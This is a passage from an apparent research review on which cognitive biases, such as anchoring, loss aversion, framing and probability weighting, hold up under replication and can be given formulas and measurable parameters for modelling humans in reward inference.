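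A replication tests one procedure, so its result may not apply to every effect with the same name. FORRT's *Seemingly incidental anchoring*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a failed attempt to show that numbers in shoppers' surroundings affect what they would pay. The team that reported the failure found strong anchoring when people had to think about the number explicitly. A designer should therefore look for a replication of the specific version of the bias that the model will include.

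### Correction for publication bias

Many biases have no large replication, only smaller published studies. Averaging these studies is risky because journals and researchers tend to leave out results that are not statistically significant.

Suppose the true effect is 0.1 and only significant positive results get published. With 25 people in each group, a study's result is significant only if the observed effect is at least 0.55. The few studies that reach this level by luck will report an average effect of 0.67. With 1,000 people in each group, an observed effect of 0.09 is enough, and the published effects will average 0.13. A reader who averaged the small published studies would think the effect was nearly seven times as large as it is, even though no study contains an error or fraud.

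Comparing small and large studies can help detect publication bias, because without it they should give the same answer on average. If the small studies show larger effects, an analyst can draw a line through the results and extend it to a hypothetical study with no sampling error. In this example, the line gives 0.03, which is too low but closer to the true 0.1 than 0.67 is. Selection models instead estimate how much less likely non-significant results were to be published, and give more weight to the non-significant results that were published. All these methods rely on assumptions about how results went missing, which analysts can only partly check.

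A dispute over nudges shows how much an estimated effect can depend on correcting for publication bias. A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any or changing their price, for example by making one the default. Many nudges rely on biases from the catalogues. Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies and estimated an average effect of 0.43. They found signs of publication bias but did not correct their headline figure for it. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They averaged several corrections, giving more weight to those that fit the data better, and estimated an effect of 0.04, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.14.

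This does not show that nudges are useless, because the studies covered everything from information leaflets to automatic enrollment, and the average may describe none of them well. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem of missing results by obtaining the full records of two American organizations that test nudges for governments. Across 126 trials, published or not, nudges increased the behavior they were meant to encourage by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in academic journals. This suggests that the typical effect is real but several times smaller than the published literature implies, which is roughly what a correction for publication bias should show.

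Corrections also depend on which result an analyst takes from each study. One meta-analysis of incidental anchoring, in which the anchor is a number unrelated to the question, gave a corrected effect of 0.40. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a post on the research blog Replication Index, recoded almost the same studies using the result each presented as its main evidence, and the corrected effect fell almost to zero.

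An effect can also remain after correction for selective reporting. *A Meta-Analytic Re-Appraisal of the Framing Effect* (Steiger and Kühberger, 2018) used only the significant results on gain-loss framing and examined how small their p-values were. A real effect produces many very small p-values, while selective reporting of a nonexistent effect produces p-values spread evenly below the significance threshold or bunched just under it. The paper estimated an effect of 0.52, close to the 0.60 in Many Labs 1. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

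### An error that replication would repeat: the hot hand

If researchers all analyze their data with the same faulty test, they will all get the same wrong answer, and neither replication nor correction for publication bias can reveal the mistake.

Basketball fans and players believe in the hot hand, the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky compared how well players shot after three hits in a row and after three misses in a row. In one of their tests, 26 college players took 100 shots each and did only a few percentage points better after hits. Gilovich and colleagues concluded that the hot hand was an illusion, and "the hot-hand fallacy" became a standard entry in catalogues of biases.

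Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found an error in this comparison. It assumes that a player without a hot hand will on average do equally well after hits and after misses. This is false for a finite sequence of shots, as three tosses of a fair coin show. For each possible sequence, the table gives the share of heads among the tosses that come right after a head.

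| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Share of these that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 |
| TTH | 0 | none |
| TTT | 0 | none |

All eight sequences are equally likely. The average of the six shares is 5/12, or about 42%, even though the coin is fair and the tosses are independent. Pooling the eight tosses that follow a head gives four heads, which is the expected 50%. The results differ because averaging the shares gives HHH, which has two heads after heads, the same weight as HTT, which has only one toss after a head, a tail.

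Averaging across players has the same effect. For a player who makes half of 100 shots and has no hot hand, the expected success rate is about 46% after three hits and above 50% after three misses. Players who do slightly better after hits therefore do considerably better than chance predicts. After Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this, the data from 1985 showed a hot hand of more than ten percentage points.

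People may still exaggerate the hot hand, but the original test is no longer good evidence that believing in it is a mistake. If a human model included the fallacy, a learner would infer that a coach who gives the ball to a player on a streak is misjudging the odds, when she may want to win and be right that this helps. The evidence for the fallacy is better in experiments where the experimenters control the true probabilities. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2024) used a laboratory experiment to estimate several biases in how people update their beliefs, and identified both the hot-hand fallacy and its opposite, the gambler's fallacy, as major sources of error.

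Simpler scoring mistakes can also create a bias or combine two different ones. *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) describes a question about a woman who wins on her first three plays of a slot machine that pays out one time in ten. The researchers who used the question counted every wrong answer as the gambler's fallacy, including the answer that her chance of winning had gone up, which the hot-hand fallacy predicts.

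### A formula that yields choice probabilities

A bias that passes the first two tests may still lack a formula that a learner can use. Probability weighting, the tendency to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, has one. Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992 that people replace a probability p with the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Their estimate of γ for gains was 0.61, which turns a 1% probability into a weight of 5.5% and a 90% probability into a weight of 71%.

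This formula can reproduce the two preferences from the 1979 study. At γ = 0.61, an 80% chance has a weight of 0.607. If people value money in proportion to its amount, an 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 2,430, which is less than a certain 3,000. A 20% chance has a weight of 0.261 and a 25% chance a weight of 0.291, so a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 1,043, which is more than the 872 for a 25% chance of 3,000. Putting these values into the noisily rational model, with β = 0.002 per unit of money, gives predictions that a learner can use directly. The model predicts that 76% of people will take the certain 3,000 in the first problem, compared with 80% in the study, and that 58% will take the chance of 4,000 in the second, compared with 65%.

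Gain-loss framing also has a formula, but a learner may not know one of its inputs, the reference point from which a person judges outcomes as gains or losses. In prospect theory, each additional unit gained or lost counts for less. In the disease problem, if the value of x lives saved is x^0.88, saving 200 people for certain is worth 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 93, so people prefer the certain option. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, a certain loss of 400 is worth −195 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth −186, so people prefer the gamble. The problem's wording supplies the reference point here, but usually nothing supplies it when someone compares two answers from a chatbot.

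The sunk cost effect has no agreed formula. A modeler could increase the value of continuing by an amount proportional to what has already been spent, or by a fixed amount if anything has been spent. The two formulas would make very different predictions about someone deciding whether to abandon a house renovation. The Many Labs test cannot distinguish between these formulas because it only compared a paid ticket with a free one. It also recorded ratings instead of choices.

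Scores from test sets do not fill this gap. Malberg and colleagues measure bias by taking the difference between two answers' distances from a reference value and dividing it by the larger distance. Distances of 10 and 20 therefore get the same score as distances of 40 and 80. This puts 30 biases on one scale, but a learner cannot recover the probability of a choice from the score.

### A parameter that someone can measure

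The last test is whether researchers can estimate the parameter for the people whose choices the learner will observe. A replicated average effect does not guarantee this, because very different populations can produce the same average.

In the original version of the disease problem, 72% of the group that read about lives saved chose the certain option, compared with 22% of the group that read about deaths. Perhaps half of all people always follow the frame and the other half ignore it, or perhaps the frame changes each person's probability of choosing the certain option by 50 percentage points. The data fit both descriptions equally well because each participant saw only one version. A learner should ignore the frame for half of the people it observes if the first description is correct, but make a partial correction for everyone if the second is.

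An average can also hide a bias completely. Gonzalez-Fernandez found that every bias in the experiment was present in some individuals, but most canceled out across the population, and only base-rate neglect had a persistent effect on the average. A designer who looked only at averages would keep base-rate neglect and discard optimism and pessimism, even though these were major sources of error in individuals.

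To measure a bias in individuals, researchers have to ask each person several questions about it. They then check reliability, often by calculating how well the person's answers agree with one another. This measure normally runs from 0 to 1, and psychologists usually want at least 0.70. Berthet and de Gardelle found that most published figures exceed this, but those for framing ranged from 0.17 to 0.85 across studies, and those for sunk cost from 0.03 to 0.76. Only 14 of the 78 studies that used several questions reported any reliability figure, and every loss aversion study they found used a single question.

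Low reliability doesn't always rule a bias out. If everyone had the same degree of bias, differences between people's scores would be entirely noise and reliability would be zero, but a model could describe everyone with one number. This is why tasks that produce large average effects can be poor at telling people apart. A designer can't tell from low reliability alone whether people hardly differ or the questions are bad.

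Aczel and colleagues found evidence that some questions used to measure biases are unreliable. They wrote two versions of a survey of 13 common tasks, changing the wording but not the biases tested, and gave them to 1,279 people. Answers within each survey were only weakly consistent, and the two versions differed in which biases seemed related. A second study of 527 people used three published versions of the tasks for each of seven biases and had similar results. A parameter estimated from one question may therefore reflect that question as much as the person. *Illusory Essences* reports the same problem elsewhere in psychology, where tasks meant to measure the same ability often barely correlate.

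### Four biases put through the tests

Probability weighting is the strongest candidate of the four biases below, at least for choices in which the person is told the odds. Gain-loss framing has equally good evidence, but is usable only where the learner can tell what people regard as a gain or a loss. The evidence for sunk cost lacks an experiment that varies the amount spent and records choices. Money priming fails at the first step, and nothing in the wider literature justifies reconsidering it. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Money Priming* (Lodder et al., 2019) found that preregistered experiments showed an effect close to zero.

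| Bias | Direct replication | Publication bias | Formula for choices | Measurable parameter | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability weighting | Yes: 16 of 17 prospect theory problems, in 19 countries | Low risk: the 19-country study reported all 17 problems | Yes: w(p) | Yes: γ, from choices between gambles | Shortlist where people know the odds |
| Gain-loss framing | Yes: 0.60 in Many Labs 1 | Survives correction, at 0.52 | Yes, if the reference point is known | Partly: reliability from 0.17 to 0.85 | Shortlist where the wording sets the reference point |
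| Sunk cost | Yes, but small: about 0.3 in Many Labs 1 | Low risk: Many Labs 1 reported all 13 findings | Several candidates, none agreed | Doubtful: reliability from 0.03 to 0.76 | Hold until a formula has been fitted to choices |
| Money priming | No: −0.02 in Many Labs 1 | Fails: near zero in preregistered experiments | None | None | Drop |

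## Anchoring: strong in estimates, uncertain in valuations

Anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later answer, has some of the strongest evidence of any catalogued bias, but most of that evidence comes from questions of fact. Researchers also use the term for the claims that anchors change the prices people will pay or accept, and that numbers in the surroundings, such as the one in a restaurant's name, affect people who never have to think about them. Reward inference depends mainly on the claim about prices, because a stated price, unlike a guess about the length of a river, is direct evidence of how much a person values something.

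### Estimates of fact

In the standard procedure, people say whether the right answer is above or below some number and then give their own estimate. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get the number, then asked about quantities such as the percentage of United Nations members that are African. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) asked for the length of the Mississippi, which is 2,320 miles. The median estimate was 300 miles among people who had first considered 70 miles, and 1,500 among those who had considered 2,000.

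A simple formula treats the answer as a mix of two numbers:

stated answer = (1 − a) × answer without the anchor + a × anchor

The anchor weight a is the share of the estimate that comes from the anchor. Raising the anchor by 1,930 miles raised the median estimate by 1,200, so a was about 0.62 in this case.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found that the answers of people who saw high and low anchors differed by an average of 0.825 standard deviations. The effect remained large after correction for publication bias, and the first Many Labs project also replicated it. But about 94% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than sampling error, so the average poorly predicts the effect in any one task. The effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number or when participants had money at stake, and experiments on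 valuations often have both features.

### What people will pay

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported the best-known evidence that anchors affect prices. In one experiment, 55 MBA students turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price in dollars. They said whether they would buy each of six products at that price, then stated the most they would pay. The products included wine, chocolates and computer equipment, and were worth between $10 and $100, according to the researchers' later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*.

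The students had a reason to answer honestly. The experimenters could draw a price at random and sell a student the product if that price was below her stated maximum. A student who overstated her maximum might have to pay more than the product was worth to her, and one who understated it might miss a bargain.

Students whose numbers were in the highest fifth offered two to three and a half times as much as those in the lowest fifth. For one bottle of wine, the average offers were $27.91 and $8.64, respectively. The two groups' anchors differed by about 80, so the anchor weight was roughly 0.24.

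The students still priced the products sensibly relative to each other, which is why Ariely and colleagues called the pattern coherent. This makes the bias hard for a learner to detect. Each person's answers look consistent, because a better wine still gets a higher price than a worse one even when both prices have shifted toward an arbitrary number.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the experiment with 78 undergraduates, six similar products and random numbers from a computer. The correlations between anchors and prices were all within 0.04 of zero, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original. The group with the highest anchors offered slightly less than the group with the lowest. The researchers also found no significant effect on selling prices. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) failed to replicate a different experiment from the 2003 paper, in which people stated how much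 they would have to be paid to listen to an unpleasant sound.

Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried to find out why the results differed. For their first experiment, they recruited 116 students in class or by email. Within each group, some students used their social security numbers as anchors and others drew numbered cards. Each extra dollar in the anchor raised the average stated price by $0.19 (95% confidence interval: 0.12 to 0.26). When anchors are random, this slope is an estimate of the anchor weight. Neither the recruitment method nor the source of the number made a detectable difference.

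In a second experiment, with 82 students, the slope was 0.23, and presenting the task as a class activity rather than an experiment made no difference. In a third experiment, 216 students drew a separate number for each product, and about half first recalled what they had paid for similar things. The slope was 0.26, and recalling past purchases did not detectably reduce it.

Yoon and colleagues also pooled their first two experiments with three earlier ones, including a Swedish study that had found anchoring for five products out of six. Only the data from Fudenberg and colleagues showed no effect. Across all the experiments, the average correlation between anchors and prices was 0.27, and the pattern of p-values gave no sign of selective reporting. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and also found a moderate average effect, although Maniadis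 had co-written the 2012 paper that found none.

By contrast, the largest test of a transparently random anchor found no clear effect on valuations. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, gave 316 participants in Amsterdam a bottle of wine worth €6 or €7.50 in the shop. Each participant rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell the wine for that amount, and then stated the lowest price they would accept. On average, a €1 higher anchor went with a stated price about €0.02 higher (slope 0.019, confidence interval −0.102 to 0.140). People with above-median anchors asked for €6.07 on average, and the rest asked for €5.79.

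### Which procedures produce the effect

The confidence interval from Amsterdam barely overlaps with the one from Yoon and colleagues' first experiment, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Some difference in procedure probably contributed, and there are two main candidates.

The first factor is whether the anchors are plausible prices. In Yoon and colleagues' first experiment, 91% of the students would pay less than $25 for a box of chocolates. Most of the possible anchors were therefore unrealistically high, and raising them had little effect. Between the lowest and highest fifths of anchors, the average price students would pay for the chocolates rose from $9.58 to $12.04, a slope of about 0.03. For a fancy dinner, which many students would pay $25 to $75 for, the average rose from $27.62 to $51.35, a slope of about 0.30. Across the pooled studies, anchors had a larger effect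 when they covered more of the range of prices people would pay. This range was narrowest in the study by Fudenberg and colleagues, but the difference explained only a small part of their null result. The plausibility of the anchors also cannot easily explain the result from Amsterdam, where they ran from zero to well above the average valuation.

Ioannidis and colleagues favor the other candidate, whether people think the number is informative. They collected 19 studies in which participants' answers had real consequences and sorted them by how informative the anchor might have seemed. Anchors had a sizable effect when they were informative or might have looked that way, and no effect when they were clearly random. They classed Social Security numbers as ambiguous because about a third of the participants in an older experiment had thought theirs were informative.

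This explanation is plausible, but the evidence has weaknesses. The results for clearly random anchors come from only two papers. If seeming informative were all that mattered, the numbered cards should have had a weaker effect than social security numbers in Yoon and colleagues' first experiment, but they did not. Ioannidis and colleagues counted the cards as ambiguous too, since the instructions did not rule out a link between the cards and the products' true prices. That is a fair reading, but they made it after the results were published.

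*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* gives better evidence on the general point because it varied the procedure experimentally, in a preregistered study with 1,968 participants. Anchors had smaller effects when they were less informative about the answer or when people felt they knew the topic well. Mental load increased anchoring. Paying people for accurate answers made little or no difference, which casts doubt on the idea that valuations are less prone to anchoring simply because people have something to lose.

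Anchoring is therefore most likely to affect prices when people explicitly consider buying or selling at a plausible price, have some reason to think that price is informative, and are unsure what the item is worth to them.

### Numbers in the surroundings

The evidence is much weaker for incidental anchoring, the claim that numbers in people's surroundings influence their judgments. In one well-known example, diners were willing to pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?* (Shanks et al., 2020) tested this kind of effect in three studies and is listed in FORRT's atlas as a failed replication. Another FORRT entry, *Incidental environmental anchors*, records a second failure in Many Labs 2, where the effect on sales estimates was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in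 the original study.

A designer can therefore leave these numbers out of the human model. Including them would also require the learner to identify which of the many numbers around a person had affected her, and a record of her choices would rarely show this.

### What the mechanism implies for the formula

The mixing formula is convenient, but psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens, and their explanations imply different formulas.

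Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust until an answer seems plausible. Suppose someone thinks any price between $15 and $25 would be reasonable for a lamp. Whether she first considers $60 or $600, she adjusts downward and stops at $25. With a = 0.3 and a true value of $20, the mixing formula instead gives $32 and $194. If people do stop at the edge of the plausible range, a modeler should cap the effect there, which would also fit the results for chocolates. But the details are still in dispute, and *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in only one direction from the anchor.

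A rival explanation, selective accessibility, is that considering the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. After judging whether an average German car cost more or less than 40,000 marks, people recognized words such as "Mercedes" faster than words for cheaper cars. After an anchor of 20,000 marks, the pattern reversed. A formula for this would give more weight to facts that agree with the anchor, so the modeler would need to know what each person knows about the product. This explanation also implies that obviously irrelevant anchors should work about as well as relevant ones. The metastudy's results fit it less well than they fit adjustment, or theories in which anchoring grows with the noise in people's judgments.

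If people treat the anchor as a hint, as Ioannidis and colleagues suggest, its weight should depend on how reliable the hint seems. One way to write this is

a = u² / (u² + h²)

where u is the person's uncertainty about the value and h is the error she expects in the hint, both as standard deviations. With u = 10 and h = 20, the weight is 0.2. If she is less familiar with the product and u is 20, the weight rises to 0.5. If she knows that the number came from a die, h is effectively infinite and the weight is zero. On this account, some anchoring is not a bias at all. A buyer who reasonably takes a number as evidence of quality, or of the price elsewhere, has a real reason to change her offer, and a learner that corrected for the change would be discarding part of her actual valuation.

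Finally, the anchor may change how people use the dollar scale without changing what they think of the product. A person would then state a distorted price but choose normally between two products, so a model that learns only from comparisons would not need to correct for anchoring. Yoon and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause in valuations, because the anchors in the studies they pooled always ranged from 0 to 99, but their effect varied with the range of prices people would pay.

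### Why a personal anchor weight is hard to measure

If some people were consistently more prone to anchoring than others, a learner could give each person her own weight. Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined this using more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*. They found that scores for individual susceptibility were unreliable, so a person's score on one set of questions is a poor guide to how strongly anchors will affect her next answers. General measures of thinking style don't seem to be a substitute. In Yoon and colleagues' third experiment, neither a test of reflective thinking nor a questionnaire about enjoying mental effort predicted who was more prone to anchoring.

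One person's anchor weight is hard to estimate from a few prices. Suppose a person prices six products after seeing a different random number for each. The anchors have a standard deviation of $20, and so do the differences between her valuations and the average person's. The standard error of her anchor weight is then about 0.4, which is larger than any average weight that Yoon and colleagues found. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 400 products. Asking about the same product again with a new anchor would hold her tastes constant, but she may remember her first answer and stay close to it.

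Turner and Schley developed the Anchor Integration Model partly to measure individual differences in anchoring, and fitted it to data from two experiments. A better model can extract more information from a person's answers, but not enough to make up for having very few. With so few answers, partial pooling, which mixes a person's own data with the population average, would give nearly all the weight to the average.

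### The cost of the wrong weight

To recover a person's true value from her stated price, a learner has to reverse the mixing formula:

true value = (stated price − a × anchor) / (1 − a)

Suppose she considers a price of 60 and then says she would pay 24. The table shows how much the inferred value depends on the assumed weight.

| Assumed weight | Where such a weight might come from | Inferred true value |
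|---|---|---|
| 0 | No anchoring | 24 |
| 0.02 | Estimate of Ioannidis and colleagues | 23.3 |
| 0.05 | A small effect | 22.1 |
| 0.14 | Top of their confidence interval | 18.1 |
| 0.19 | First experiment of Yoon and colleagues | 15.6 |
| 0.26 | Their third experiment | 11.4 |
| 0.3 | A somewhat larger effect | 8.57 |
| 0.62 | The Mississippi question | −34.7 |

The evidence on valuations supports weights from about zero to somewhat above 0.2, and the inferred value falls by about half as the weight rises across that range. If a designer instead takes the weight from evidence on questions of fact, as in the last row, the learner can infer that the buyer would pay to avoid a product for which she has just offered 24.

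The size of the error follows from the formula:

error in inferred value = (true weight − assumed weight) × (anchor − true value) / (1 − assumed weight)

A wrong weight therefore causes little error when the anchor is close to the true value. Because the correction divides by (1 − assumed weight), an unnecessary correction causes a slightly larger error than a missing one. If the true value is 20 and the anchor is 60, ignoring a true weight of 0.2 makes the inferred value 8 too high, while assuming a weight of 0.2 when there is no anchoring makes it 10 too low.

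How much this matters depends on what the system does with the value. If a person prices several products after seeing the same anchor, a system that ignores the anchor will still rank them in the right order. But an anchor with a weight of 0.3 shrinks the differences between her prices by 30%. The system can still choose the product she values most as a gift, but it may misjudge whether a product is worth its cost. Ignoring anchors can also cause errors when a system compares people. If two people both value a product at 20 but see anchors of 10 and 90, their stated prices will be 17 and 41. A system that gives the product to whoever values it most will then favor the second person, even though they value it equally.

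### When to encode anchoring and when to remove it

When designers write the questions, they should usually remove the anchor, since this works whatever weight people actually give it. They can ask someone what she would pay before showing her any number, or ask her to choose between products without mentioning prices.

If researchers need to mention a price, they can limit the question to whether a buyer would buy at that price. Under the mixing formula, considering a price p changes her value v to (1 − a) × v + a × p, which is above p exactly when v is above p, so the anchor doesn't change which answer is correct for her. If she is noisily rational, she behaves as if her rationality parameter were β × (1 − a). She therefore seems less reliable, but the price at which she would say yes half the time is still v. This works only for her first answer about a product, because the first price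 may still affect her when she considers the next price. It also fails if she takes a high price as a sign of quality.

Designers working with existing data may have to model the anchor. Encoding it is reasonable if people explicitly considered a plausible price before stating their own and the records include that price. The anchor's weight should be estimated from a similar procedure with similar products. If the anchors were assigned at random, the learner can estimate an average weight from the data, using the slope from a regression of stated prices on anchors. Otherwise, about 0.2 is a reasonable starting point for familiar consumer goods, but designers should also run the inference with a weight of zero. If the two runs would lead the system to act differently, it should ask the person again without the anchor.

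A model should leave out anchoring when people clearly knew the anchor was random or never had to consider it. It should also leave out anchoring when the records don't show which anchor people saw, because the learner would then have to guess both the anchor and its weight, and almost any stated price would fit almost any true value.

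## Loss aversion: which size to use, and when it disappears

Loss aversion is the tendency to weight a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Its size, like the right anchor weight, depends on how researchers put the question. Published averages run from 1.31 to 2.25, and some researchers deny that people have the bias in general. Designers who leave loss aversion out of the human model still take a position in this dispute, because their model assumes a size of exactly 1.

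### What λ measures

In prospect theory, a gain of x is usually worth x^α to a person, and a loss of x is worth −λ × x^α. The exponent α makes the value of a gain or loss grow less than proportionally with its size. The loss-aversion coefficient λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. Losses and gains weigh the same at λ = 1, and gains weigh more when λ is below 1.

*Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), in the science magazine Undark, gives the example of an even chance of winning $20 or losing $15. This bet often puts people off even though it pays $2.50 on average. If α is 1, the bet is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × λ × 15, which is negative when λ is above 1.33. Someone with λ = 2.25 values it at about −$6.90 and refuses, while someone with λ = 1.31 would just about accept.

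Only choices that mix gains and losses reveal λ in this way. If every possible outcome is a loss, λ multiplies all of them equally and cancels out, as Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in the working paper *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*. Whether someone prefers to lose $10 for certain or to risk losing $25 on a coin toss therefore doesn't depend on her λ.

Researchers also disagree about how to define loss aversion. In an appendix to the published version of the study, Brown and colleagues list six definitions. Some compare the values of a gain and a loss, while others compare how steeply value changes on either side of zero. One common variant gives gains and losses different exponents, which makes λ depend on the unit of money. If the exponent is 0.88 for gains and 0.80 for losses, a person with λ = 2 in dollars has λ = 2.9 in cents, although she makes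 the same choices. In the working paper, 112 of 522 estimates come from such models.

### Risk aversion, the endowment effect and status quo bias

People can refuse a bet without giving losses extra weight. Someone is risk averse in the traditional sense if an extra dollar matters less to her the richer she is, and she will turn down some gambles that contain no losses. One way to separate this from loss aversion is to offer an even chance of winning $40 or losing $20, then add $20 to every outcome, including the outcome of refusing. The second choice is between $20 for certain and an even chance of $60 or nothing. A person with λ = 2.25 and no risk aversion refuses the first gamble but accepts the second, because it contains no losses. A person who refuses the first gamble only because she is risk averse should also refuse the second, because being $20 richer leaves her choice almost unchanged.

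Traditional risk aversion is a poor explanation for refusing small bets, because it implies that people would also refuse extremely favorable large ones. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if it is a person's only reason for turning down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, and she would do so at any level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious. One of the main attractions of loss aversion was that it can explain the first refusal without implying the second.

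The endowment effect is the tendency to demand more for something one owns than one would pay to get it. In an experiment at Cornell University, students who owned a mug wanted about twice as much for it as other students would pay. Loss aversion is one explanation, because the owner loses a mug and the buyer only gains one. Collins (2019) gives another in *The case against loss aversion*, which is that people with no strong view about what a mug is worth may keep whatever they have out of inertia.

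The endowment effect can also reverse. Pryor, Perfors and Howe (2018), in *Reversing the endowment effect*, found that people who receive something undesirable will sometimes swap it for something equally undesirable, even when the choice has real consequences. Loss aversion predicts that they should keep it, because the loss from taking on the new item should outweigh the gain from getting rid of the old one. This evidence makes the gap between buying and selling prices an unsafe basis for estimating λ, although it does not show that owners of desirable things are free of loss aversion.

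Status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, is harder to separate because most experiments on λ ask people to accept or reject a gamble, and rejecting it means that nothing changes. A model can include both effects:

log odds of accepting = b + β × (gain − λ × loss)

Here b is a general tendency to say yes or, if it is negative, no. Suppose two people each accept a gamble half the time when it offers an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10. One has λ = 2 and b = 0. The other has λ = 1 and a general reluctance to gamble equivalent to $10. If both amounts double, the loss-averse person still accepts half the time, but at β = 0.1 the reluctant person accepts 73% of the time. Varying the stakes can therefore separate the two effects in principle, but it takes a lot of data and assumes that λ does not change with the stakes.

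### Why the averages differ

The most famous estimate, 2.25, was also the first. It comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper and is the median for 25 graduate students at elite American universities, who made hypothetical choices between lotteries. There is little other reason to use it as an estimate for people in general, but Brown and colleagues note that researchers still use it in simulations of financial markets.

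The published version of the meta-analysis, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), gives a mean loss aversion of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean is between 1.820 and 2.102. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, estimated it at only 1.31. According to Brown and colleagues, that figure is based on 19 estimates from 17 articles. A third meta-analysis, by Neumann and Böckenholt (2014), covers how shoppers choose between brands.

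| Source | Evidence | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 25 students, hypothetical lotteries | 2.25 (median) |
| Brown and colleagues | 607 estimates from 150 articles of many kinds | 1.955 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt | 109 estimates from 33 studies of product choice | 1.49, or 1.73 after allowing for sources of variation between estimates |
| Walasek and colleagues | 19 estimates from 17 articles on gambles | 1.31 |

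Different inclusion rules explain part of the gap. Brown and colleagues accepted any article that estimated a loss-aversion coefficient, whether from laboratory gambles, share prices, transport surveys or television game shows. Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments whose gambles mixed gains and losses and whose original data they could get. They also left out experiments that adapted each question to the person's earlier answers.

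Walasek and colleagues fitted one version of prospect theory to all their data, with the same exponent for gains and losses, while Brown and colleagues used each article's estimate as reported, so differences in definitions and formulas remained. Using one model makes the estimates more comparable, but if that model is wrong, the same mistake affects all of them.

The choice between means and medians also has a large effect. A few people with a very high λ can pull the mean up a lot, but low values can't pull it down as far because λ can't be below zero. In the 85 cases in Brown and colleagues' working paper where researchers reported both statistics for the same participants, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. The median of all the estimates in the paper was 1.69, closer to the figures for product choice than to 2.25.

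Publication bias probably plays a smaller part. Estimates in unpublished papers were about 0.27 lower than in published ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Imprecise studies tended to report high values. This pattern is a common sign of selective publication, but it could also arise because estimates of λ have a lower limit and no upper limit.

The interval from 1.820 to 2.102 describes uncertainty about the average λ across the literature, and the value in a new task could fall well outside it. In the working paper, the estimated standard deviation of λ between papers is 0.743. With the skewed distribution that Brown and colleagues fitted, this implies that 95% of papers have a true average between about 0.9 and 3.8. Both 1.31 and 2.25 are well inside that range. Differences in study design explained only 14.4% of the variation between estimates, so a designer cannot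 determine the right λ from the setting alone. λ also varies between people within a study, and some people give gains more weight than losses.

### Whether small losses loom larger

Gal and Rucker (2017) argue in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* that losses outweigh gains in some contexts but not as a general rule, and that social scientists have kept believing in a general rule despite evidence against it. According to Undark, Gal's doubts go back to 2003, when he ran his own version of the mug experiment as a graduate student. He got the usual result but did not think it supported loss aversion.

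Collins, in *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption*, reports Yechiam's argument that the 1979 paper on prospect theory contained no experiments that support loss aversion. Yechiam (2018) also explains why small losses are the important test. A large loss can have further consequences, such as leaving someone unable to pay the rent, so it may be rational to do almost anything to avoid it. If people overweight only large losses, they may be responding to these consequences. Loss aversion is supposed to apply to small losses too, where such consequences can't explain it.

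These two explanations have different implications for reward inference. If a person refuses to risk her rent, her refusal reflects what she values, and a learner that treated it as a bias would leave a real concern out of the reward function it infers for her. If she refuses to risk $5, a bias is a more plausible explanation.

Mrkva, Johnson, Gächter and Herrmann replied in 2020 that loss aversion is present even at small stakes. In one of their tasks, people accepted or rejected a series of coin tosses. Each toss could win them €6 or lose them a set amount, which rose from €2 to €7 over the series. The average λ was above 1 in all their studies of gambles and investments, and above 2.25 in most of them. People with a higher λ also showed a stronger endowment effect.

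Zeif and Yechiam examined whether the task itself had produced these results. In one version, people considered investments with an even chance of gaining $100 or losing $10, $25, $50 or $100. A person's λ was the gain divided by the smallest loss they rejected. It was 10 for someone who rejected all four investments, 0 for someone who accepted all four, and 4, 2 or 1 for people in between. A participant who was equally likely to get any of these five scores would have an average λ of 3.4, so careless answers look like strong loss aversion.

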